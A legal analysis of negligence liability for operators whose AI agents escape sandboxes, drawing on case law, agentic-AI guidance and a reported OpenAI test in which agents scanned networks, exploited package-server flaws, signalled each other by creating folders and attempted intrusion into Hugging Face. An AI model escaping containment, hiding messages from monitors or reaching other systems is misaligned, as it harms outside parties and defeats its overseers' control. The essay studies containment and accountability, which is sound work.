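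Removing a safeguard makes the remaining ones more valuable. A court might accept that OpenAI had to run ExploitGym without its classifiers, which would have defeated the test. It could then expect OpenAI to add another safeguard, such as having someone watch the run with authority to stop it. OpenAI would find it harder to justify the lack of standing instructions, because they would have taken almost no effort to add and its later experiments suggest that they would have helped. It would have to show that the instructions would have spoiled the test.

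US courts also take into account any skill or knowledge a defendant has beyond that of most people, so a developer with its own security researchers must use what they know. A florist whose agent answers e-mails need not have the same knowledge. But inexperience does not excuse a defendant who takes on a dangerous job. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent driver. A court would probably make no allowance for a florist that gave its agent administrator privileges on a shared server without understanding what those privileges allowed.

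Finally, the risk can grow while the agent works. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, criticised OpenAI for relying on an assessment made at the start of the test. Alabi argues that a long task can create new risks as the agent gains new abilities. After each change, the operator should reconsider what the agent can do, which tools it should have and whether it should continue. Hand similarly observed that barges are more dangerous when a storm threatens.

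OpenAI's full report, published after Alabi spoke, complicates the criticism. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff did reconsider a running test after an alert, and decided it could go on. The responders had seen agents scanning the network and using a package server to reach other systems, and a court would ask whether continuing was sensible given that evidence. The logistics company could make such decisions easier by choosing in advance which events require a review, such as the agent finding a new credential, trying to get round a blocked connection or running for much longer than expected.

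### Not giving the agent access

An operator can also decline to give an agent a tool or connection. The burden of this precaution is the value of the work the agent cannot do without it, or the cost of doing that work another way.

The logistics company's agent uses its network connection only to fetch packages. Suppose an engineer could check the packages and copy them into the sandbox by hand, at a cost of $10,000 a year in staff time, and that cutting the connection would remove nearly all the remaining risk. With the original agent, the container and the virtual machine leave an expected loss of $20,000. Cutting the connection would prevent most of that loss for half as much, so reasonable care requires it. If the company had cut the connection before buying the virtual machine, it might not have needed to buy it. The order in which a court considers precautions can affect the result,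 and a sensible operator looks for the cheapest effective one first.

The case for removing access is even clearer when the agent never uses it. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1967), a ship spilled oil into Sydney Harbour and the oil caught fire. The Privy Council, hearing an Australian appeal, thought the chance of a fire was small but still held the ship's operators liable, because a reasonable engineer would not have ignored even a small risk that was so easy to prevent. Removing an unused permission takes minutes, so an operator will find it hard to justify keeping one that creates any real danger to outsiders.

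Courts are more cautious about telling a business to stop an activity. In *Latimer v AEC* (1953), a flood left a factory floor slippery, and the owners spread sawdust over as much of it as they could. A worker slipped on an untreated part, but the House of Lords held that the danger had not been serious enough to require closing the factory. Lord Reid was stricter in *Bolton v Stone*. He thought that if a cricket ground exposed outsiders to a substantial risk, nobody should play there, however hard it was to make the ground safe. Later English judges, however, have generally taken the cost of precautions into account.

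A victim therefore has a better chance with a narrow complaint, such as that the company should not have connected the agent to a particular server. A court can weigh the cost of that one precaution against the risk. To accept the broader complaint that the company should not have used an AI agent, a judge would have to condemn a common and useful practice.

OpenAI's research environment allowed different levels of access for different workloads. OpenAI intended some to run without internet or tool access, while others needed limited use of a browser or packages. It supplied the packages through Artifactory partly to reduce direct contact with outside systems, so Artifactory was itself a precaution. A victim would need to show that the ExploitGym agents could have worked without Artifactory, or that OpenAI could have loaded the necessary packages beforehand.

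### Specialised agents and the "Reasonable Agent" standard

Some scholars would judge the agent as well as the operator's choices. Kolt starts from the law of agency, under which a human agent must show the care and competence normal for agents in similar circumstances, taking into account any special skills the agent has. For AI, this suggests a higher standard for a specialized agent, such as one built to repair logistics software, than for a general-purpose agent doing the same work.

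Kolt finds the rule reasonable at first sight but worries that well-resourced developers such as OpenAI and Google might avoid building specialised agents to escape the higher standard. Smaller companies would then build them, perhaps less safely.

The worry holds only if a developer or operator can lower its liability by choosing a general-purpose agent, and negligence law need not allow that. An operator may be careless in giving a delicate job to an unsuitable general assistant. Moreover, the rule Kolt borrows governs what a human agent owes the person who appointed them, not what anyone owes strangers. Protecting strangers may even require stronger containment for a general-purpose agent, since it can do many harmful things that a narrow tool cannot.

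Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, aimed mainly at developers. It would judge an AI agent by whether its design includes four features:

- Before a high-risk action, such as one that cannot be undone or that affects a third party, the agent describes what it plans to do and waits for confirmation.
- When the agent gives advice that people may rely on, it shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
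- During a long task, the system checks from time to time that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal. It may do this by renewing permissions, limiting the number of actions or using an outside checker.
- The developer or operator keeps records of instructions, actions and approvals in a form that reveals tampering.

Yao notes that coding agents already ask for approval before technical steps such as running a command. Yao's proposal would extend this to legally important steps, such as making a large payment or publishing a factual claim about somebody. A user who knowingly switches off the confirmations could share the blame, but a general instruction to work alone would not excuse the developer for every serious action that followed.

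Under this standard, a court can inspect the code, the records and the user interface instead of having to estimate probabilities. Mukherjee and Chang's related proposal in *Operational Agency* (2026) is to treat an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care, so that a court could trace the system's behaviour back to the people who designed and deployed it.

But a safety feature can be present and still not work. Yao concedes that the proposal is untested, that people may get used to confirmation requests, and that regular checks may encourage users to bypass them. Confirmation also does little to prevent an escape, because it stops only actions the system recognises as risky. OpenAI's agents passed messages by creating folders in Artifactory, and few systems would ask a person to approve a new folder.

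A fixed list would also demand too much of an agent that suggests recipes, which hardly needs records that reveal tampering, and too little of a hacking test, which needs far more than the four features. Yao partly avoids this problem by asking only for checks in proportion to the risk, but deciding what is proportionate requires the same comparison of cost and risk that the list was meant to replace. A court could sensibly use the list as evidence, much as it uses industry practice, and still ask whether another precaution was worth its cost. No known ruling has adopted either proposal.

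### Unknown probabilities and hindsight

A real logistics company could not know that its risk was 2%. Escapes are too rare and too recent for reliable statistics, and a new model may behave differently from the one it replaces. Kolt doubts whether a rule that limits liability to foreseeable harm suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict. Foreseeability is also flexible. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because making the defendant pay seems unfair.

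Hand had no figures either. He judged that a careless accident was likely enough, and the burden of keeping a bargee aboard small enough, to make the comparison clear. A rough estimate can settle many cases about AI agents in the same way. With $4 million at stake, the $30,000 virtual machine is worth buying if it reduces the yearly chance of the loss by more than 0.75 percentage points. The parties' experts would have to argue only about whether the reduction was above or below that level, and they would need an exact probability only if it was close.

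This defence of the formula fails for very large and very unlikely losses. If an escape could do $10 billion of damage, and one expert puts the yearly chance at one in a thousand and another at one in a million, the expected loss is either $10 million or $10,000. The formula can then justify almost any answer, and a judge or jury has to decide how much uncertainty a careful organisation would tolerate. They may decide partly that the operator should have found out more before starting, since testing is itself a precaution with a cost.

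If the yearly chance of an escape is 2%, a company has about an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one, so a clean ten-year record would be weak evidence that its precautions were good enough.

Hindsight distorts the estimate in the other direction, because an accident seems more predictable once it has happened. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in an experiment published in 1995. Some participants decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and about three quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Others learned that the city had declined the precaution and that a flood had followed, and most of them judged the city negligent. An attempt to correct for hindsight made no significant difference.

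Someone who knows about the attack on Hugging Face will also read OpenAI's records from May with hindsight. A note written to find out whether anyone had a missing file now seems like the start of a conspiracy, but it may have seemed merely odd at the time. Hindsight matters less for the alert of 27 June, because a victim could rely on what OpenAI's staff already knew that day.

Courts have some protection against hindsight. In the United States, a claimant generally cannot use repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant was careless before it. A victim therefore generally could not use the small virtual machines that OpenAI introduced on 20 July to prove that its earlier containers were inadequate, but could mention them if OpenAI claimed that nothing stronger had been feasible. Documents written before the accident are more useful to both sides. If the logistics company had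 recorded why it declined the $50,000 monitoring service and what facts would change that decision, a court could check its reasoning against what was known at the time. The same record would count against the company if those facts had changed and it had not reviewed the decision.

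## Industry practice, technical standards and statutes as measures of enough

The logistics company cannot calculate its risk exactly, so it would like to measure its precautions against a more definite standard, such as what other companies do, what security agencies recommend or what a statute requires. Courts in the United States and England accept all of these as evidence, but falling short of one usually hurts a defendant more than meeting it helps.

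### When a whole trade is behind

In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale blew up off New Jersey and sank two of the barges. Other tugs on the route had heard a government station's forecast and taken shelter, but these two had no working radio. Their owner argued that tug companies did not generally supply radios to their crews.

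In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand, who later wrote the formula for weighing precautions, rejected the argument that following common practice is enough. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable but thought a whole trade could be too slow to adopt a new device. A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and a tug pulling barges cannot easily ride out a storm, so a careful owner would have supplied one. Practice in the trade was mixed, since one tug line supplied radios and some captains brought their own, but lawyers often cite the case as if Hand had condemned a unanimous industry.

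Operators of AI agents may be in a similar position. Containers are the most common sandbox, so a company that used one can show that it did what most others do. The victim would answer that virtual machines isolate an agent better and do not cost much more. Under Hand's reasoning, a court could agree with the victim. The operator's evidence would still have some value, because a precaution that few companies take may be expensive or impractical, and a jury may hesitate to call an entire industry careless.

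An operator that does less than its competitors is more likely to be found negligent. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. This evidence is not conclusive. In *Brown v Rolls-Royce* (1960), a worker developed dermatitis after handling oil. Other employers commonly supplied a protective cream, but Rolls-Royce's medical officer doubted that it worked, and the House of Lords held that the company had not been negligent. An operator could similarly defend not using a popular monitoring product if it had tested the product and found that its agent could easily evade it.

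The parties will also argue about which companies' practice should set the standard. The logistics company would compare itself with other logistics firms, and the victim would compare it with software companies that give agents a command line. The victim's comparison is fairer, because the danger depends far more on what the agent can do than on its owner's industry.

Courts defer more to doctors than to most other defendants. English judges ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way, and many US states largely let the profession set its own standard. US courts have mostly refused to treat computer specialists as professionals in this sense, so an operator cannot count on the same deference.

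### Breaking a safety statute, and obeying one

A statute can settle whether someone was careless. In *Martin v Herzog* (1920), a car had hit and killed a man who was driving a buggy at night without the lights New York law required. The state's highest court held that the unexcused failure to carry lights was negligence in itself, which counted against his widow's claim. Under this rule, called negligence per se, a breach of a safety statute is a breach of the duty of care. A claimant who relies on it must still prove that the breach caused the damage.

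The rule applies only if the legislature meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm that occurred. English law has a similar limit. In *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner ignored an order to keep animals in pens, and a storm washed the claimant's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved the sheep, but the claim failed because the order was meant to stop disease from spreading.

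US states give negligence per se different force. In California, breach of a statute creates a presumption of carelessness, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a careful person who wanted to obey the law would have done. English courts do not use negligence per se, but they may treat a breach as evidence of negligence. They also allow a separate claim for breach of statutory duty if Parliament intended one.

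Courts typically regard compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, unless a legislature has decided otherwise, according to Van der Merwe and colleagues. In *Gryc v Dayton-Hudson* (1980), for example, Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld an award for severe burns that Lee Ann Gryc suffered in 1969, aged four, when her pyjamas caught fire at a kitchen stove. The fabric had passed the flammability test required by federal law, but there was evidence that the manufacturer knew the test was a poor guide to safety. The award included $1 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim. The case concerned a defective product, but an operator would face much the same problem if it knew that its agent could get around a control that satisfied the regulations.

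Compliance with a statute is most persuasive when lawmakers considered the risk that caused the harm and the circumstances were ordinary. Few operators can make this argument when an AI agent escapes, because US statutes rarely specify how an ordinary business must contain one, and most of the specific advice is voluntary.

### What current guidance asks of operators

Six agencies, including the US agency CISA, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) on 1 May 2026, about ten weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. According to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), it was the first cyber-security guidance from the agencies' five countries specifically about AI agents. PAI Platform's summary, *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), says the agencies advise organisations never to give agents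 broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A passage quoted in AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* (2026) also tells organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put containment and the ability to reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency.

Taken literally, the advice about low-risk tasks would rule out much of what companies now use agents for. A victim could cite it against the logistics company, whose agent held a key to the company's cloud account. The company could reply that the agencies meant the advice for other users. *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* (2026), from the consultancy Forrester, describes the guidance as aimed at high-impact systems that support governments and critical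 infrastructure, though Forrester expects wider adoption.

In December 2025 OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a list of risks and suggested remedies that has no legal force. The risks include planted instructions that change an agent's goal, misuse of tools, excessive privileges and unexpected code execution. OWASP recommends "least agency", which means giving an agent no more autonomy than its task needs. The list's entry on rogue agents also covers agents that collude or exploit the way they are scored. Hugging Face could use that entry to argue that such behaviour was foreseeable seven months before the attack, although a general warning is weaker evidence than the alerts OpenAI received from its own systems.

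Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework, which is also voluntary, recommends that organisations assess the risks before deploying an agent, limit its tools and permissions, and give it an identity traceable to a responsible person or department. Under the framework, agents that run code should work in isolated environments with limited network and data access. People should approve high-stakes or irreversible steps, and organisations should check that this approval has not become automatic.

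The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) may eventually publish the most influential standard, but it has not yet published one for agents. Its catalogue SP 800-53 lists general security controls, which federal agencies must use and many companies adopt voluntarily. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a complete set of controls adapted from such a catalogue. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. By 20 October 2026 it had published only the concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026). NIST had just renamed the project because an executive order now requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

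NIST also has a broader initiative on standards for agents, which the law firm Pillsbury thinks could lead to guidance that influences what customers demand of suppliers and perhaps what regulators expect. Until such guidance exists, a company that claims to follow "the NIST standard for agents" is relying on general controls or on a proposal.

| Guidance | Date and status | Isolation | Network limits | Narrow credentials | Human approval | Logs | Stop control |
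|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | May 2026; voluntary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for risky actions | Yes | Fail-safe defaults |
| OWASP *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* | December 2025; voluntary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for high-impact actions | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* | January 2026; voluntary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for high-stakes or irreversible actions | Yes | Yes |
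| NIST SP 800-53 | Revised 2020, updated 2025; mandatory for federal agencies | Yes | Yes | Yes | For some commands, not specific to agents | Yes | None specific to agents |
| NIST overlays for agents | Proposed August 2025; unpublished at 20 October 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Voluntary guidance can decide a case. In *Ward v Ritz Hotel* (1992), a man fell over a hotel balustrade that was lower than a British Standard recommended. The standard was not legally binding, but the English Court of Appeal treated it as strong evidence and held the hotel liable. If the logistics company's agent used one permanent credential for everything, the company would have to explain why it had ignored advice that all the published documents give.

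Having all of these controls would not prove that the company took reasonable care. OpenAI had containers, network controls, monitoring and staff who could stop a test, and its agents still escaped. An expert witness would need to examine how well each control worked.

### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires operators of high-risk AI systems to follow the providers' instructions, monitor the systems and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Operators must also keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to believe a system presents a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

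The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts.

Even then, Article 26 will not cover most coding agents. The listed uses include acting as a safety component in managing road traffic or an electricity supply, but not repairing route-planning software. The Act also exempts much of the testing developers do before releasing a system, so Article 26 would probably not govern a test like OpenAI's.

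The Act gives victims no right to compensation, so they depend on national law. Section 823(2) of the German Civil Code makes a person liable for breaking a law intended to protect someone else, and the victim can recover even purely financial losses. A German court would first have to decide that Article 26 is such a law. Elsewhere, a victim could cite a breach of Article 26 as evidence of carelessness.

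### Safe harbours in Ohio and Texas

A safe harbour protects a defendant who has met stated requirements. Since November 2018 an Ohio statute has given businesses a defence to tort claims that allege poor security led to a data breach. The business must prove that it maintained and followed a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's SP 800-53. The programme must suit the size of the business and the sensitivity of its data. When the framework changes, the business has a year to conform to the new version.

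The statute focuses on personal information that a business owns or licenses. It could help the logistics company if its agent leaked the payroll and employees sued, but it is unlikely to help against a claim by a stranger whose server the agent broke into. It offers no defence to a claim for deleted files or spoiled food.

Texas's AI statute, in force since January 2026, bans certain conduct, such as developing an AI system with the intent to incite people to commit crimes. A defendant can avoid liability under the statute if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the statute, so the defence does not protect a defendant from a victim's negligence claim.

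A separate 2025 Texas law protects businesses with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages after a data breach if they had a suitable security programme. They may still have to compensate the victims.

### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

California considered a much stronger safe harbour. SB 813, introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, would have let private organisations certify AI models and applications. The March 2025 version made certification a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. It protected developers, deployers and users even if negligent, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Under that version, the logistics company could have avoided liability for its own careless configuration if it used a certified application.

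McNerney then agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified model or application had taken due care. Victims could rebut the presumption with evidence, and it did not cover operators. The version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the legislature later removed the presumption too. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the June 2026 version would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. The final text omits the commission and its standards.

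Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under section 8898.4 as enacted, in the official text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a standard identified under the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that AI caused harm. The Act does not protect audited firms from civil lawsuits, and a jury can consider the audit and still find the firm careless. The Act does not require audits, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a firm liable under it.

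This provision may change little, because a court would probably have considered a sound audit relevant anyway. It is also unclear which standards will count. California's Government Operations Agency must set criteria by 1 January 2028 for approving expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. The agency must also consult working groups on identifying standards, but the Act does not require it to write safety standards for AI systems.

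AB 1405, signed the same day, regulates the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that the agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029, after which nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a purely technical test of a sandbox might fall outside the registration rule.

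A registered auditor may not negotiate for a job with the audited company during the audit. An earlier version of the rule would have also banned such jobs for 12 months afterwards. If the logistics company relies on an audit from 2027, it will have to prove the auditor's competence and independence without the register. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws are only a first step towards future audit requirements.

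### A company's own policies and promises

A company's own written rules are also evidence. In *Dillenbeck v City of Los Angeles* (1968), a police car answering an emergency call collided with another car and killed its driver. The California Supreme Court held that the jury should have seen the police department's bulletins on emergency driving. Such rules help a jury decide what was reasonable, but do not by themselves set the legal standard.

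Suppose the logistics company's policy requires an engineer to investigate every blocked connection within an hour. The agent triggers twelve alerts on a Sunday, and nobody looks at them until Monday. A victim could use the policy to show that the company recognised the danger and thought a quick response was feasible. The company might reply that the policy required more than reasonable care. That argument works better in New York, where the highest court held in *Gilson v Metropolitan Opera* (2005) that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule requires more than reasonable care.

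The largest AI developers have less freedom over their policies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires them to publish a safety framework for their most advanced models and comply with it. Only the state's attorney general can seek the Act's penalties. A victim could try to use a breach to establish negligence per se, but the Act is mainly about catastrophic risks, such as serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. A court might therefore find that a smaller intrusion is not the kind of harm the Act was meant to prevent, as the English court found for the lost sheep in *Gorris v Scott*. The victim could still offer the developer's breach of its framework as evidence of carelessness, as with any other policy. California's lawsuit against OpenAI includes an untested allegation that the company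 broke its own internal policies.

A public promise about safety can lead to other claims. A customer who bought an agent because the seller promised that it could not leave its sandbox may be able to sue for breach of contract or misrepresentation. A stranger did not rely on the promise, so for them it is mainly evidence of what the seller knew and thought it could achieve. Regulators may be able to act on a misleading promise even when nobody has suffered a loss.

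*OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Agent Escape and Attempted Intrusion of Hugging Face* (2026), by the law firm Vorys, warns that intentionally relaxing safeguards for a test may increase a company's exposure to liability by showing that it knew the risks. A record of that decision could also help the company if it showed that the company added other precautions to compensate.

Companies might respond by writing vague policies or none at all, but an operator with no rule for handling alerts would look careless. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) advises organisations to build "defensible records of risk mitigation". For the logistics company, a promise to review alerts by the next working day might be more defensible than a one-hour deadline it regularly misses, provided somebody could stop the agent over the weekend.

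### The case for and against safe harbours

Without a safe harbour, the logistics company can take every precaution its advisers recommend and still not know whether a jury will think it did enough. It may spend too much on precautions or give up a useful agent. With a clear rule, it could plan, and it would gain protection by meeting the standard. Third parties could also benefit if the promise of protection persuaded careless operators to improve their sandboxes. A group of academics and civil society experts who supported SB 813 in 2025 argued that independent experts could keep standards up to date as AI changed, and that legal clarity would encourage adoption.

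The Senate Judiciary Committee thought that immunity would weaken the incentive to be careful. Once a developer had its certificate, it would have little economic reason to look for new dangers, and safety could become a "check-the-box" exercise. Operators might even avoid investigating a certified system, because they could be held liable only for intentional misconduct. The committee imagined a company that notices serious problems with certified self-driving software but puts its vehicles on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer.

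Certifiers might also compete for clients by lowering their standards. SB 813's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. The enacted version lets auditors accept payment from the firms they assess but forbids payment that depends on the result. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though auditors may still be lenient in order to be hired again.

Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents claimants' lawyers, argued that a safe harbour was unnecessary because a company that meets a certifier's good standards can already tell the court so. A complete defence makes a difference mainly when the standards are poor, and then the victim bears the loss. This is a strong objection, but the group underestimates the value of certainty, because a company that wins only after a three-year lawsuit has still paid for the lawsuit.

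The speed of change is a harder problem for supporters. OpenAI's agents used a different flaw in Artifactory each month from May to July, while NIST took more than a year to move from proposing overlays for agents to renaming the project. Ohio's one-year grace period would be generous for technology that changes this quickly. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that tort law can adapt better than regulation because courts assess each case after the harm occurs. But those decisions may take years to guide anyone else.

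A legislature could instead offer a narrower safe harbour, protecting an operator from the claim that it should have chosen a stronger sandbox if the sandbox met a recent standard and an independent tester had tried to break out of it. The protection would end once the operator learned of a specific danger the standard did not address. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had a defence for the original design of its sandbox, but a jury could still have considered the company's decision to continue the test after the alert of 27 June.

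## When the agent gets out through a software bug

No legislature has given operators such a defence, so ordinary negligence law decides whether the logistics company must pay when its agent gets out through a bug. The company probably would not have to pay if it could not have known of the bug and its other precautions were reasonable. The second condition is often harder to meet. A bug that surprised everyone may do damage only because of a failure the operator could have prevented, such as leaving an alert unread. The victim must also show that the operator should have foreseen that kind of harm, and the operator may argue that the agent's use of the bug relieves the operator of liability.

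### Known and unknown flaws

On 7 March 2017 the Apache Software Foundation announced a serious flaw in Struts, a toolkit for building websites, and released a fix. The US Department of Homeland Security alerted the credit bureau Equifax the next day. Equifax's own policy required staff to install such a fix within 48 hours, but nobody installed it on the website where consumers disputed entries in their credit records. Attackers got in through that website in May and stole the personal data of about 147 million people before Equifax noticed them at the end of July.

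In *In re Equifax* (2019), Judge Thomas Thrash of the federal court in Atlanta let the consumers' negligence claims go ahead. Equifax had moved to dismiss them, arguing that the hackers' crime relieved it of liability. Thrash rejected this argument because, on the facts alleged, Equifax could have expected hackers to attack. Equifax agreed to settle later that year and paid at least $380 million into a fund for consumers. No court decided whether it had been careless.

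In late May 2023, a criminal group called Clop began exploiting a zero-day flaw in MOVEit, a program for sending large files. By the time the maker, Progress Software, released a fix on 31 May, Clop had copied data from many of Progress's customers. The people whose data it took sued Progress and the customers. Dinzeo (2025) reported in *Progress, users beat some US claims in MOVEit case* that a federal judge had substantially narrowed the litigation but allowed key negligence claims to proceed against Progress, four groups of MOVEit users chosen as test cases, and those users' clients.

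The MOVEit ruling suggests that a defendant cannot end a negligence claim at the outset just by calling the flaw a zero-day. It does not establish that a company is careless if it fails to repair a flaw nobody knew about, because the court ruled before anyone had proved anything, and whether a defendant could have discovered a flaw is usually a question of fact for later. Progress wrote the code and could have searched it for mistakes. The mistake was of a familiar type, SQL injection, which lets an outsider slip commands into a database and which programmers have long known how to prevent. A customer had much less chance of finding it, but a claimant could still ask why the customer kept so many records on an internet-facing server. Both cases involved people whose data the defendants held or handled, so they are weaker guides to what an operator owes a stranger.

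*Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) is a well-known English case on dangers that nobody could have known about. In 1947 a hospital kept glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, which seeped in through cracks too fine to see, and the injections paralysed two men. The Court of Appeal held that the staff had not been negligent, because the profession did not learn of this danger until 1951. Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at a 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles". He added that a hospital that continued the practice after the profession had been warned of the danger could not complain if a court found it negligent.

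Some flaws fall between Equifax's and MOVEit's. A vendor may announce a flaw before a fix is ready, and a careful operator may then have to disconnect the program for a few days. An operator may also be the only one who knows about a flaw, because its logs show its agent using it.

AI agents may also change how much an operator can reasonably be expected to discover. Ramakrishnan cites Anthropic's April 2026 claim that one of its newest models had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. An operator with access to a model like that could have it search the package server for flaws before putting another agent behind it. As this gets cheaper, a court may give less weight to an operator's evidence that nobody knew of the flaw, and more to whether anybody looked for it. For now, a court is unlikely to expect a logistics company to search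 a commercial product for flaws that its maker had missed.

### Other precautions that would have stopped or shortened the escape

Equifax made other mistakes besides leaving the website unrepaired. A device meant to inspect encrypted traffic had stopped doing so months earlier because a digital certificate had expired, and staff noticed the attackers soon after they renewed it. The attackers had also found unencrypted passwords that opened dozens of databases unconnected with the website. Even if the Struts flaw had been a zero-day, the consumers could have complained about the certificate and the passwords.

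A victim making this kind of claim must prove that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a night watchman drank tea containing arsenic, and a casualty doctor carelessly sent him home without examining him. The man died, but his widow's claim failed because he would have died even if the doctor had treated him properly.

Whether the company is liable for poor monitoring may depend on a few hours. Suppose the logistics company's agent gets out through an unknown flaw at 1:00 on a Sunday morning. An alert goes out at 1:20, but nobody reads it. The agent enters the supplier's computers at 3:00, copies some files and overwrites the cooling software at 5:00. If a reasonable company would have stopped the agent within an hour of the alert, the supplier would have lost nothing, so the company's carelessness caused the whole loss.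 If three hours would have been reasonable, the agent would have run until 4:20. The supplier would still have had an intrusion to investigate, but its food would not have spoiled. If the company could reasonably have left the alert until Monday, its failure to read it on Sunday was not careless.

The company could argue that a narrower credential would only have sent the agent looking for another way in. This is plausible, because OpenAI's agents found a new flaw in Artifactory after the company had closed the previous route. But the victim only has to show that the narrower credential would more likely than not have prevented the harm, and doesn't have to rule out every other way in. The argument could also hurt the company, because the victim can ask why it relied on ordinary obstacles if its agent would have defeated any of them.

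### A foreseeable kind of harm by an unforeseen route

Courts do not require a defendant to have foreseen exactly how an accident would happen. In 1958 Post Office workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole during a tea break, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. Two boys aged eight and ten took one of the lamps to explore. The lamp fell into the hole, the paraffin vaporised and exploded, and the younger boy fell in and was badly burned. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords accepted that nobody could have foreseen an explosion. The Post Office was still liable, because a child playing with a paraffin lamp might well burn himself, and the boy had suffered burns.

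A year later the English Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964). A worker knocked the cover of a heating bath into molten liquid at about 800°C. The liquid splashed nobody. A minute or two later, the heat caused a chemical change in the cover that released steam, and the liquid erupted and burned Doughty, who was standing nearby. Nobody had known the material could do this. The court held that an eruption was a different danger from a splash, so the employer was not liable.

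Both victims were burned, so the two cases are hard to reconcile without asking what each defendant did wrong. The Post Office should have kept children away from the lamps and the hole, and the boy was hurt because it didn't. The factory's only possible mistake was letting the cover fall where the liquid might splash someone, and that danger had passed before the eruption.

In the United States, section 29 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct tortious, meaning wrongful under tort law. In one of its illustrations, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter was careless because the child might have shot someone, so he is not liable for the broken toe.

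The Iowa Supreme Court adopted this test in *Thompson v Kaczinski* (2009). A couple had taken a trampoline apart and left the pieces in their yard near a country road. Some weeks later a storm blew one piece onto the road, and a driver swerved to avoid it and crashed. The trial judge dismissed the claim, but the Supreme Court sent it back, ruling that a jury could find that leaving the pieces there was careless because they might blow onto the road.

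If the logistics company carelessly left a hole in its sandbox, this was careless because the agent might reach and damage other people's computers, which is what happened to the supplier. The agent's exact route matters little, much as the explosion mattered little in *Hughes*. The company would rely on *Doughty* and compare the package server to the cover in that case, because everyone had wrongly thought each was harmless. The comparison is weak if the company was careless about containment, because a sandbox is meant to stop escapes by any route. It is much stronger if the company was careless only about something else.

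Suppose the company forgot to set a spending limit that would have stopped the agent on Friday evening. The agent keeps running, and on Sunday it escapes through an unknown flaw and wipes the supplier's server. The missing limit contributed to the harm, because with it the agent would not have been running on Sunday. But if the only reason for the limit was to avoid a large cloud bill, the company would not be liable for the supplier's loss under section 29. The supplier would answer that operators also use spending limits to halt an agent that has gone wrong. A jury might have to decide which purpose a sensible company would have had for the limit.

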